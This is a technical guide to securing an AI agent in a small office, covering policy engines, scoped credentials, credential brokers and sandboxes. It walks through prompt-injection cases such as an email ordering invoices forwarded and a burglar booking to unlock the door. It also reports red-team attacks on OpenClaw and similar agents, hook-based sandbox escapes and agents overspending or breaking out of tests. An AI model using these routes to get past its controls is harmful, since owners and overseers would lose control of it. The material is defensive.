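We can't rank the systems from these figures, because the models and tasks differ. The figures also overstate the gain for anyone using a recent model. In the multi-agent test, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers in a large test had some success against every frontier model included. With a strong model, a policy engine is mainly useful for protecting against attacks that aren't in any benchmark yet.

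Rules on tool calls offer the best trade-off for the office. They cause few tasks to fail, and the owner can add a condition about where data came from in the one or two places where it matters most.

### Rules that depend on history

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. Reading a customer's file is normal, and so is contacting a website, but an agent that contacts a website after reading the file could leak it. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such chains. The three-capability rule is also meant to break them. To catch them, a policy engine has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

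Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has released an open-source tool that does this, called Strands Box, as a developer preview for recent Macs. It runs the agent in a sandbox and routes its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, each checkpoint uses a policy engine that blocks anything no rule allows. The checkpoints share one record of events, so a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer file, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

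With a history of the agent's actions, rules can also limit order and quantity. A rule might let an agent publish code only after its tests pass, or spend no more than $100 a day through a payment service. In AWS's example, an agent can post to Slack three times in ten minutes. If it tries a fourth time in that period, it gets an error that names the rule, so it can wait before trying again.

AWS wrote a language called Dogwood for these rules. InfoQ (2026) reports that rules about what must eventually happen are still on Dogwood's roadmap. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, already supports some rules of that kind. For example, a security team could require that every incident ticket an agent opens is eventually closed. CaMeLoT checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries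 to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who explained the design of Strands Box, acknowledges that it relies on more trusted code than simpler kinds of isolation do, including complicated parts such as the interpreters, and that "more code means more opportunity for bugs." A bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily, but Brooker doesn't claim that this eliminates the risk.

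An owner could also accidentally create a gap by granting the agent a folder directly in the settings file. The operating system enforces the folder's boundary, but the policy engine does not detect what the agent reads or writes there. A rule that blocks web requests after the agent opens a customer file would not work for customer files in that folder.

### Who writes the rules?

The office owner knows what the agent should do but has never written a security policy. Phone apps solve a similar problem by asking users to approve a few broad permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) brings this approach to agents. Many online services group their operations into scopes, such as "read mail" or "manage calendar". MiniScope arranges the scopes from narrow to broad, calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve any that are new.

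MiniScope's calculation of permissions does better than a language model's judgement. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions, commercial models found the smallest set 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and open-source models only 20 to 34 per cent. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the type of user. It also can't stop misuse within a scope the user has approved.

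There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the office agent needs a client's phone number and could find it in the contacts or the calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost formula to make such choices, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the formula's answer is the only one.

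In a larger organisation, an administrator can write rules that apply to every task. Progent supports this with fixed policies ranked by priority, so a rule written for one task can't permit anything that a higher-priority policy forbids. The administrator understands the systems better than the user does but can't predict each request.

A model can write rules for each request, but requests are often vague. "Sort out the invoices" could mean filing them, paying them or deleting old ones. A model that writes the rules should do so before it reads anything an attacker could have written or changed. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. A model predicts what a task needs before any project files or tool results are available, and the software turns the prediction into an upper limit for the whole task. Brooker says that leading coding agents already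 write Dogwood rules well, although people can find them hard to read. That is a problem for the office owner, who would be approving rules without understanding them.

The office can avoid most of this because its three tasks rarely change. The owner can describe them in plain language and have a model draft the rules. Someone with technical experience should then read the draft and try some forbidden actions before anyone connects the agent to real mail. After that, only a person should change the rules, and the agent should have no access to the file that holds them.

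### The office's five permissions

The policy below has one permission for each of the five things the office's tasks need. The office has three email addresses, for appointments, invoices and arrivals. The harness starts a new session for every message and sets the task according to the address the sender used, so the model's output doesn't affect which task is set.

```
Refuse anything not allowed below.

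MAILBOX
  allow reading a message
    if it is the message that started this session
  allow sending a reply
    if the task is "appointments"
    and the only recipient is the sender of that message
    and the reply has no attachments

CALENDAR
  allow viewing free times
    if the task is "appointments"
  allow adding or moving a booking
    if the task is "appointments"
    and the new time is free and within office hours
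    and the booking belongs to the sender of that message

INVOICE FOLDER
  allow saving a file
    if the task is "invoices"
    and the file came attached to that message
    and the folder has no file with that name

DOOR LOCK
  allow unlocking the front door once
    if the task is "arrivals"
    and the sender has a booking that starts within 15 minutes
    and the time is within office hours

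MODEL SERVICE
  allow sending the session's text
    if the address is the chosen provider's
```

The policy leaves out many permissions on purpose. The agent can add invoices but can't open, replace or delete old ones, and it can't use the terminal or the browser. Several rules depend on the sender's address, so the mail server has to reject messages with forged addresses. Otherwise, a stranger could pose as a client and move their booking.

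Suppose a stranger writes to the appointments address and hides an order in the message to forward last month's invoices to a second address. In the worst case, the model obeys completely:

1. It proposes opening the invoice folder. No rule allows reading that folder, so the engine refuses.
2. It proposes searching old mail for the invoices. The agent can read only the message that started the session, so the engine refuses again.
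3. It proposes writing to the second address. The only permitted recipient is the sender, so the engine refuses that too.
4. It offers the stranger an appointment on Thursday, which the rules allow.

The policy engine didn't need to detect the attack or interpret the email. The attacker could still make the agent reply to the sender's own address, but the only private information in the session is the free times, which the agent gives to anyone who asks for an appointment.

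### When a permitted action is the wrong one

Suppose a burglar emails the appointments address, posing as a new client. The email contains no hidden text. It asks for a meeting on Thursday at half past twelve, when the staff are usually at lunch. The time is free, so the agent books it. On Thursday the burglar emails the arrivals address from the street. The engine finds a booking under the burglar's email address, at the right time and within office hours, and the agent unlocks the door.

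The rules allowed every action in this attack, and the model did for the burglar what the owner wanted it to do for real clients. Checking visitors against the bookings is necessary, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the agent creates bookings from strangers' emails and the burglar had asked for one in advance.

The owner can fix this particular hole by borrowing an idea from CaMeL and recording where each booking came from. The door rule would get one more condition:

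```
    and a member of staff confirmed the booking
```

This takes the staff some time for each booking, and a convincing burglar might still fool them. Until the office has a reliable way to confirm visitors, the owner should delete the door permission.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they can't ensure that a permitted action is right. Whether it is right often depends on facts the engine doesn't have, such as who is standing outside. Even when nobody is attacking, the agent could misread an email and book the wrong day, or file a fraudulent invoice that someone later pays. It could also promise a client a discount, because the rule on replies restricts the recipient and attachments but not the wording.

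The owner should therefore consider the worst result each rule could allow, as with each task. For example, the calendar rule could let the agent fill a day with false bookings, and a daily limit would reduce how many it could make.

### When the action checked is not the action run

Even a well-written rule fails if the computer does something different from what the engine checked. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, which covers flaws known by 18 March 2026, found this problem repeatedly in OpenClaw.

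One kind of flaw in OpenClaw arose because it checked commands against a list of forbidden options but looked only for exact matches. Many command-line programs accept shortened options, so a program might treat `--del` as `--delete`. The check would allow the short form, and the program would carry out the forbidden action. A list of permitted commands is safer here because the engine refuses any spelling that isn't on the list.

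In another, OpenClaw didn't tie its approval of a command to a particular file. If an owner approves a program called "report", the name alone doesn't determine which file on the disk will run. Restrictions also failed to carry over when an agent started a child session to handle part of its work, so the child session could be less confined than the original.

CertiK recommends checking an action in its final form, after the software has expanded every abbreviation and worked out every file path. It recommends doing this on every route by which an action can run. In the office, the agent might ask to save a file as `invoices/../payroll/march.xlsx`. The path starts with the invoice folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the file would end up in payroll. The engine has to work out the real location before applying the rule. CertiK found that several parts of OpenClaw had their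 own code for checking paths, and that more than one of them had similar mistakes. A single shared check would leave fewer places for such mistakes.

Some actions may never reach the engine. Progent can run as a proxy, a go-between that needs no changes to the agent, but it then can't control the agent's built-in tools. An owner who sees this setup block a forbidden email might wrongly assume that it also blocks the built-in file tool. The office should therefore test each rule through every tool that could perform the action, and switch off any tool the engine can't check.

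## Give the agent its own limited credentials

The office's policy engine checks only the tool calls that reach it. Someone who copies the agent's mailbox token can use it from another computer, where the owner's five permissions don't apply. Limits on the token itself still apply there, because the mail service enforces them.

### Borrowed passwords and permanent keys

Giving an agent the owner's password, or an API key that never expires, is often the quickest way to get it working, but the logs then show only the owner's account, so it's hard to tell who did what. NIST considers this problem most serious for financial transactions and health information.

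The password or key also tends to give too much access, as the token at PocketOS did. Many API keys give access to everything a service offers, and someone who has a password can often change it and lock the owner out.

Finally, a thief can reuse the agent's credentials, since most keys and tokens work for anyone who has a copy. An agent passes these credentials between tools and over networks, and they can leak at each step. If the stolen credential is the owner's password, the owner has to change it everywhere it is used.

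Companies have trouble setting up anything better. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, which sells identity software. More than three-quarters of the North American developers and senior leaders surveyed said their companies were running or building agents. Only 22.1 per cent of those companies were progressing as fast as they intended, partly because identity systems couldn't support agents.

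### A separate identity

The first step is to give the agent its own accounts. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a useful rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent doing a job for the business acts under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do:

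permitted actions = A(agent) ∩ A(person)

In Thakker's examples, an agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, and one that changes a company's servers usually works for a particular engineer. The office agent works for the business when it answers appointment mail. If a colleague without payroll access asks it for the payroll file, the agent should send the colleague's identity with the request so that the file server can refuse.

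The office already has separate addresses for appointments, invoices and arrivals. The owner can move them to a mailbox that belongs to the agent and share the calendar with the agent's account. The agent then has no access to the owner's private mail. It also can't use emailed links to reset the owner's passwords, as long as no account uses one of the three addresses for recovery.

Giving the agent its own identity also creates an account that someone may forget to remove. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, warns about identities that remain after an agent is gone, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. It also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its authorisation stays the same. The office should keep the agent's accounts on the same list as the staff's, with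 a responsible person and a review date for each. Larger organisations can use SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems.

The agent also has to prove its identity, and a password saved on the disk would be another secret to steal. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, solves this by giving running programs cryptographic identities. Software such as SPIRE checks facts about the program, for example which user account started it or which container it runs in. If the facts match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document that other services can verify, so the program doesn't need a stored password to get started.

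*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE as one possible way to identify agents. SPIFFE suits companies that run many services, but it is more than a six-person office needs. It also can't detect prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still the same program in the same container.

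### A delegation and a narrow token

The owner next has to authorise the agent to act, without handing over a password. OAuth is the usual standard for this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to outside tools and data, relies on it too. For the office calendar, it works roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the owner to the calendar service's own sign-in page.
2. The owner signs in there and sees which permissions the agent is requesting.
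3. If the owner approves, the service gives the harness an access token with those permissions and an expiry time.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the service checks it before acting.

The agent never receives the password, and the owner can cancel its access without changing the password. The service also has a record of what the owner approved and for which program. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange lets one token identify both the owner, whose access it is, and the agent using it.

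A token should work with only one service. If a token lists the calendar service as its intended recipient, the mail service should reject it. But a token's permissions can still be too broad, and NIST cautions that switching to modern standards doesn't fix this automatically. A typical permission might be "manage calendar", which covers every booking even when the agent needs to move only one.

Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let a program describe the access it wants in detail. A request to move one client's meeting might contain this:

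```
{
  "type": "calendar_change",
  "actions": ["move"],
  "booking": "4471",
  "new_time": "Thursday 15:00"
}
```

A token limited to this request would prevent the agent from deleting the booking or moving anyone else's. The owner can't add this protection alone, because the calendar service has to enforce the token's limits. If the service offers only a "manage calendar" permission, the office has to use its policy engine to enforce the narrower rule.

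Transaction Tokens are meant for requests that pass through several programs. Suppose the office agent calls a booking program to move a meeting, and the booking program calls a messaging program to text the client. The second call identifies the booking program, but not who started the request or what they were allowed to do. A Transaction Token carries that information along the chain. NIST says the aim is to help ensure that authority shrinks as programs pass it on. The specification is still in development, and an office with one agent has little use for it yet.

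A thief can still use a leaked token unless it is a proof-of-possession token, which requires a second secret that is never sent with the request. In one version, called DPoP, the agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key.

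This works only if the thief can't also copy the private key. If the token and key are in the same folder, malware can take both. Thakker recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

### How long a stolen credential works

Early expiry limits the damage even if a thief has everything needed to use a credential. Suppose a credential lasts for time T and the thief steals it at a random moment t during that time. The time left is T − t, and its average is:

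(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

A key that the owner replaces every 90 days therefore stays usable for an average of 45 days after a theft. A ten-minute token stays usable for an average of five minutes, which is 12,960 times shorter. If a credential has a lifetime T, the chance that it still works after a delay d from the theft is 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T.

| Credential | Average time usable after theft | Chance it still works an hour later |
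|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | No limit until someone revokes it | 100% |
| Key replaced every 90 days | 45 days | 99.95% |
| Eight-hour token | 4 hours | 87.5% |
| Ten-minute token | 5 minutes | 0% |

The averages hold only if the theft happens at a random moment. A ten-minute token found in an old log or backup has probably expired already. Malware running on the office computer could copy each new token as it arrives, so short expiry would offer little protection against it.

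Expiry also helps less than the table suggests if the agent holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without the owner signing in again. Thakker calls a refresh token stored beside the agent "a long-lived secret by another name." If it lasts 90 days and the thief can use it, the average exposure is back to 45 days. The office agent needs renewal because it answers mail at night, when nobody is there to sign in, so the owner should keep the refresh token where the agent can't read it.

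Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. A stolen credential works until it expires or its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. Railway's engineers noticed their intruder after six and a half hours. If the office noticed a theft as quickly and revoked the credential immediately, a 90-day key would be exposed for about six and a half hours instead of 45 days. Revocation would make no difference to a ten-minute token, which would already have expired. Short expiry is most valuable to an office that might never notice the theft.

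Revocation isn't always immediate. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. Disconnecting the agent's computer also won't cancel credentials that someone has copied elsewhere. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that has access to several connected services. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. The office's inventory should record where to revoke each credential, and the owner should try revoking them before an emergency.

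NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse on 15 September.

### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They cover companies and consumers, and Biometric Update describes them as a starting blueprint. The table groups the requirements Biometric Update describes and applies them to the office.

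| What the tenets require | How the office could meet it |
|---|---|
| The agent has an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, traceable to whoever launched it | The agent has its own accounts, and the office's list names the owner as responsible |
| Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent uses short-lived tokens for its mailbox and the shared calendar, and the owner can cancel them |
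| People take part when the stakes rise | A member of staff confirms a booking before it can open the door |
| The system separates what the agent may do from what it decides to try | The model proposes a tool call, and the policy engine decides whether it runs |
| The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter | The harness sends its log to a machine where the agent can't write |

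NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk. It says several of them must be combined to stop a confused deputy attack, such as the email with a hidden order to forward invoices: a recorded delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the model, and deterministic access decisions.

In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues raise questions that suggest where today's standards fall short of the tenets. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends. They also ask how to bind an agent's identity to the person who approved something, and how to make logs of its actions tamper-proof. OAuth can record that the owner granted access to the calendar, but it doesn't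 establish that the owner wanted this particular booking moved.

Adoption also lags behind the standards. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed control than deployed systems provide. Rich Authorization Requests, for example, help only where a service supports them.

More of the roughly 650 responses to the concept paper favored adapting existing standards than replacing them, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. NCCoE is accepting comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. An owner setting up an agent today should adapt existing standards, since the services the agent uses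 already accept them.

### When a service can't tell the agent from its owner

A company can register its own agents and decide how they sign in, but a shop or bank can't do this for a customer's agent. If the agent uses the customer's password, it looks like an ordinary customer, and the business can't give narrower permissions to an agent it hasn't recognised.

In NIST's concept paper, the project's first phase excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, but NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords), is looking at ways to give agents their own sign-in credentials tied to a user. NIST describes this work as early and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

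Better sign-in alone won't show whether the customer wanted a purchase. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, points out that an agent can present a valid passkey even when nobody has verified its specific intent. Frances Zelazny of Prove, an identity company, wants to bind a biometric to the account. This would give better evidence of whose account it is, but an agent acting for the right person can still buy the wrong thing. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, says legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations.

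A separate permission for each kind of action would help. An agent checking a delivery needs only shipping information, and the shop could require further permission before the agent changes the address or buys anything. In the Okta survey, only 37 per cent of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions for them or handle routine tasks. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. The survey measured stated willingness rather than behaviour, and Okta benefits if businesses buy systems that offer these controls.

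The office has the same problem with a supplier's website that allows only one login per customer. The owner could ask the supplier for a second account that can only download invoices, or have the invoices emailed. If neither is possible, a person should download them. The owner should also refuse if the agent asks for the password in the chat. MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that it could be used to collect passwords. The protocol includes its own warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

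### Credential brokers

Some services accept only a permanent API key, not a short-lived token. A credential broker, a program that runs outside the sandbox, keeps such a key away from the agent. It receives the agent's requests, adds the key and forwards them to approved destinations.

Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, includes a broker of this kind. If the office used it for the model provider's key, it would work as follows:

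1. The owner saves the real key in the operating system's password store, outside the sandbox.
2. Nono starts a proxy outside the sandbox and the agent inside it. The agent's settings contain a random placeholder where the key would normally be, and the proxy's address in place of the provider's.
3. The agent sends its request to the proxy with the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks the placeholder and the destination. If both are acceptable, it substitutes the real key and sends the request to the provider.
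5. The proxy passes the provider's reply back to the agent.

If a hidden instruction makes the agent email all its settings to a stranger, the stranger gets the placeholder, which the model provider will reject because it never issued it. The proxy also refuses any request the agent tries to send to the stranger's website, because the site isn't on its list.

For services that use OAuth, a broker can keep the refresh token and obtain a short-lived access token for each call. Thakker considers this the strongest arrangement. The agent never holds the access token, and a token that leaks after leaving the broker soon expires.

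A broker that adds credentials to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy, so the list of allowed destinations is essential. If several agents share one credential behind the broker, the service's logs won't show which agent made a request. If the broker forwards the agent's own token to other services, the token could be stolen from those services too. And if an approved service repeats a request's headers in its response, as some testing tools do, the agent could read the real key there.

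Thakker also says that a vault on the same computer as the agent "hasn't protected the secret, only moved it." This is a fair objection to running Nono's proxy on the office computer, though I would put it less strongly.

Moving the secret helps if the sandbox stops the agent from reading the password store and the proxy's memory. If the agent escapes, or the owner starts it outside the sandbox under the same login, it may be able to fetch the key directly. Running the broker on a second machine would remove that weakness but give the office another computer to maintain.

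### A hijacked agent still has valid access

Expiry, proof of possession and brokers mainly protect against someone who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection doesn't need to copy the credential, because the agent can use its valid token, its software will sign the proof, and the broker will add the real key to any request to an approved destination.

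When a token expires, the agent or its harness can request another. An attacker who controls the agent for a day can therefore use 144 ten-minute tokens in a row and have access for the full 24 hours. A 90-day key would give the attacker the same 24 hours, so short-lived tokens lose the large advantage they had in the theft calculation.

Thakker describes a case in which agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Ten-minute tokens would have expired 216 times, but the spending could have continued if they renewed automatically. A spending limit on the account would have stopped it much sooner.

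The office can reduce the damage by letting only the harness request tokens. The harness already starts a new session for each message, so it can request one token for that message's task and refuse to renew it. If an appointment email hijacks the agent, the attacker then gets at most ten minutes of access to the calendar. The token's permissions still matter more than its lifetime, because the attacker can send another email to start another session, and ten minutes is long enough to delete every booking if the token covers them all.

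## Isolate the agent from the operating system and the network

A policy engine checks an agent's tool calls, but it can't check what a program does after a tool has started it. Suppose the office adds a tool that converts invoices to text, and a flaw in the converter lets a malicious invoice run its own code. The engine would check only the call to the converter, which is permitted, so a sandbox is needed to stop the code from searching the computer for client files.

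NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* applies the same reasoning to coding agents, which write and run code. Attackers often use an approved tool to start a restricted one, and software that checks only the first call misses the second. Limits in the operating system apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

### What the agent still shares with the computer

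Every isolation method leaves the agent sharing something with the host (the computer it runs on), and a flaw in the shared part can let the agent escape. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or network connection.

The simplest way to isolate an agent is to run it under a separate user account. The agent then can't open the owner's private folders, but it can still read anything that all users of the computer can read, and it can contact any address on the network.

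Kernel restrictions take rights away from a single program. Linux does this with Landlock, and macOS with Seatbelt. A launcher gives the kernel a list of permitted folders, then starts the agent. The kernel refuses requests for anything else, and the limits last as long as the program runs, according to Help Net Security's *Nono*. The agent can't remove them, even if it runs under the owner's account.

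A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network. On Linux, it uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape the container. On Windows and macOS, Linux containers normally run inside a virtual machine, which adds overhead.

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. Code in this format can't open a file or contact a website unless the runtime provides a function for it. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, runs tools this way and gives them only a working folder and a list of permitted web addresses. But Pirch and colleagues note that tools IronClaw reaches through an MCP server run outside the runtime, so these limits don't cover them.

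A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent inside it shares only the hardware and the hypervisor (the software that divides the hardware between machines) with the host, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel isn't enough for the agent to reach the host. A micro-VM is a stripped-down virtual machine that uses less memory.

| Method | Shared with the host | Main cost | Hardware it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
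| Separate account | Kernel, network, files open to all users | Setting permissions on folders | Any ordinary computer |
| Kernel restrictions | Kernel, often the owner's account | Working out which files the agent needs | Any computer with a recent Linux or macOS |
| Container | Kernel | Disk space for another set of programs | Most Linux computers, including small ones |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the kernel under it | Rebuilding each tool in the right format | Even very small devices |
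| Virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor | Memory for a second operating system | Computers with memory to spare |

All five protect the host from the agent, but protecting the agent's data from a compromised host requires a different mechanism, such as a trusted execution environment.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) compares several of these methods. It describes process isolation as fast and lightweight, and says one computer can hold more micro-VMs than full virtual machines. It gives no start-up times or memory figures, so the owner has to measure them on the office computer.

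Start-up time matters less to the office than to a programmer. Suppose a sandbox takes two seconds to start and a coding agent opens a new one for each of 300 tool calls. Its user would wait ten minutes in total. If the office agent handled 60 messages a day with one sandbox each, the delay would total two minutes over the whole day. Memory is a tighter limit, because a small computer may not have enough for a second operating system.

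### What sandboxing stopped in four agents

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents in May 2026. They used the recommended default settings where they could, watched each agent's actions from inside the kernel, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Attacks on | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
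| The sandbox (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separation between users and between skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls and downloaded code (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Network limits (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Some attacks didn't apply to IronClaw or Nanobot because they lack the features involved, which makes their totals look better.

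The five sandbox attacks tried to overwrite the agent's code, extract its standing instructions, read its environment variables (settings that often contain keys), collect credentials and change its configuration. All five worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped all five. These results are good evidence that a sandbox can protect the host's files and keys from direct attacks, although the researchers didn't test long chains of attacks.

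The test also shows that a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't protect its users from each other. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent in a container, but one user could still read another's session because both were inside the container. All four agents had this flaw. The office can reduce the problem by giving each message a fresh session with its own working folder.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

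NVIDIA's red team, which attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for agents that might encounter prompt injection.

| Control | Attacks it stops | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to known addresses | Sending stolen data out, or giving an attacker remote control of the computer | Code in an invoice can't upload client files |
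| Block writes outside the agent's working folder | Changing files that run automatically, or planting a tampered copy of a program | The code can't add itself to the programs that start at login |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Changing what other software runs or what the agent reads later | A hostile email can't make the agent rewrite its own standing instructions |

The third control is necessary because programs outside the sandbox may act on a file the agent wrote inside it. Many coding tools have hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as the user submitting a prompt. The tool reads the hooks from a configuration file, often in the same folder as the agent's work. If the agent adds a command to that file, the tool may later run it outside the sandbox with the owner's full access. The sandbox doesn't block the agent's edit because the file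 is in a folder the agent is allowed to change.

Files that hold an agent's standing instructions carry a similar risk, because text an attacker adds to one will influence every later session. A configuration file in a shared project can also affect everyone who downloads the project. NVIDIA therefore wants the agent to be unable to change these files, even with the user's approval, and wants a person to edit them directly.

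NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the working folder but doesn't make it mandatory. The office should treat this block as mandatory too, because an agent that can read other folders might find a stray token and use it. The agent at PocketOS used one at the company's own cloud host, an address that an allow list might well have included. Leaving the block optional makes sense if the main worry is theft, since data that the agent reads can't leave without a network connection.

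For everything else, NVIDIA proposes four levels of rules. Some sensitive files stay off limits even if the user approves access. The agent can read and write freely in its working folder, except for configuration files, and it can perform a few other named operations its work requires. The sandbox refuses anything else unless the user approves that particular request, and NVIDIA says the agent should need new approval to repeat the action.

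### Controlling outgoing traffic

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can contact. A common design works like this:

1. The sandbox blocks every network connection except one to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. When a program in the sandbox wants to reach a website, it asks the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the address with a list of permitted ones.
4. If the address is on the list, the proxy makes the connection. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt.

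The block in the first step is essential because some programs ignore proxy settings, and malicious code will. Without the block, the proxy controls only programs that follow those settings.

Looking up an address can also leak data. Before a computer contacts a website, it sends the site's name to a name server to get the numerical address, and that name can contain stolen text. NVIDIA recommends restricting these lookups to trusted servers. It is simpler to have the proxy look up each name after checking it against the list.

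A proxy that checks only addresses can't tell whether the agent is reading from a permitted site or uploading to it. Encryption hides the rest of the request, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check what the agent is doing. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes software that can do this for common kinds of web request, so the owner could let the agent view a calendar but not change it. Decryption also exposes private data to the proxy, making it another program the owner has to trust and keep up to date.

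### What Windows, macOS and Android provide

Microsoft began testing separate accounts for agents in October 2025. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an "agent workspace" that had its own desktop and was off by default. The company has since built a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), and released it for general use on 7 October 2026.

A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent needs, and MXC enforces the list, which the agent can't edit. In an example from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent updates a website. It can change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, but it can't change that configuration, even if it concludes that doing so is the fastest way to finish.

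MXC offers four kinds of isolation, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*:

- Process containers restrict a program's access to files and the network, and start quickly.
- Session containers give the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard.
- Linux containers run Linux tools on Windows.
- Micro-VMs provide stronger separation for risky work but are still experimental.

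It can be hard to predict which files an agent needs. In learning mode, MXC blocks forbidden actions and records them, so the developer can see which rules were too strict. In permissive mode, it records the same actions but allows them, so this mode is safe only with invented data. MXC provides these records only for process containers on Windows.

The owner should check what the installed version can enforce. In its documentation for the June preview, Microsoft warned that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, and that some of the generated rules were too permissive. The Windows version couldn't yet filter by network address or exclude specific folders. The October release may have fixed these problems, but an office that installed the preview would still have them. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that central management for companies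 was also still to come in October.

MXC's process containers also run on macOS and Linux. According to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, they use Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap, a tool for building lightweight containers, on Linux. Nono, the open-source sandbox with the credential broker, uses Seatbelt and Landlock. It has no native Windows version yet, so Windows users run it inside Microsoft's Linux environment.

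Android gives each app its own user ID, which stops an agent installed as an ordinary app from opening another app's private files. The owner can undo much of that protection by granting the agent accessibility permission, which lets it read the screen and press buttons in other apps. An agent with that permission can reach the owner's bank if the banking app is open, even though it can't open that app's private files.

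### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform, partly in response to the summer's reports of agents breaking out of tests. It combines OpenShell, a free sandbox for agents, with Sentry, which monitors them from separate hardware.

In OpenShell, each agent runs in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against the policy. The supervisor also acts as a credential broker. An agent can ask for more access, and a separate program, the policy prover, then uses formal logic to check whether the proposed policy stays within limits set by the operator. If it doesn't, the prover can identify a specific action that would exceed them. The prover is similar to Progent's solver, but it compares the new policy with a fixed outer limit.

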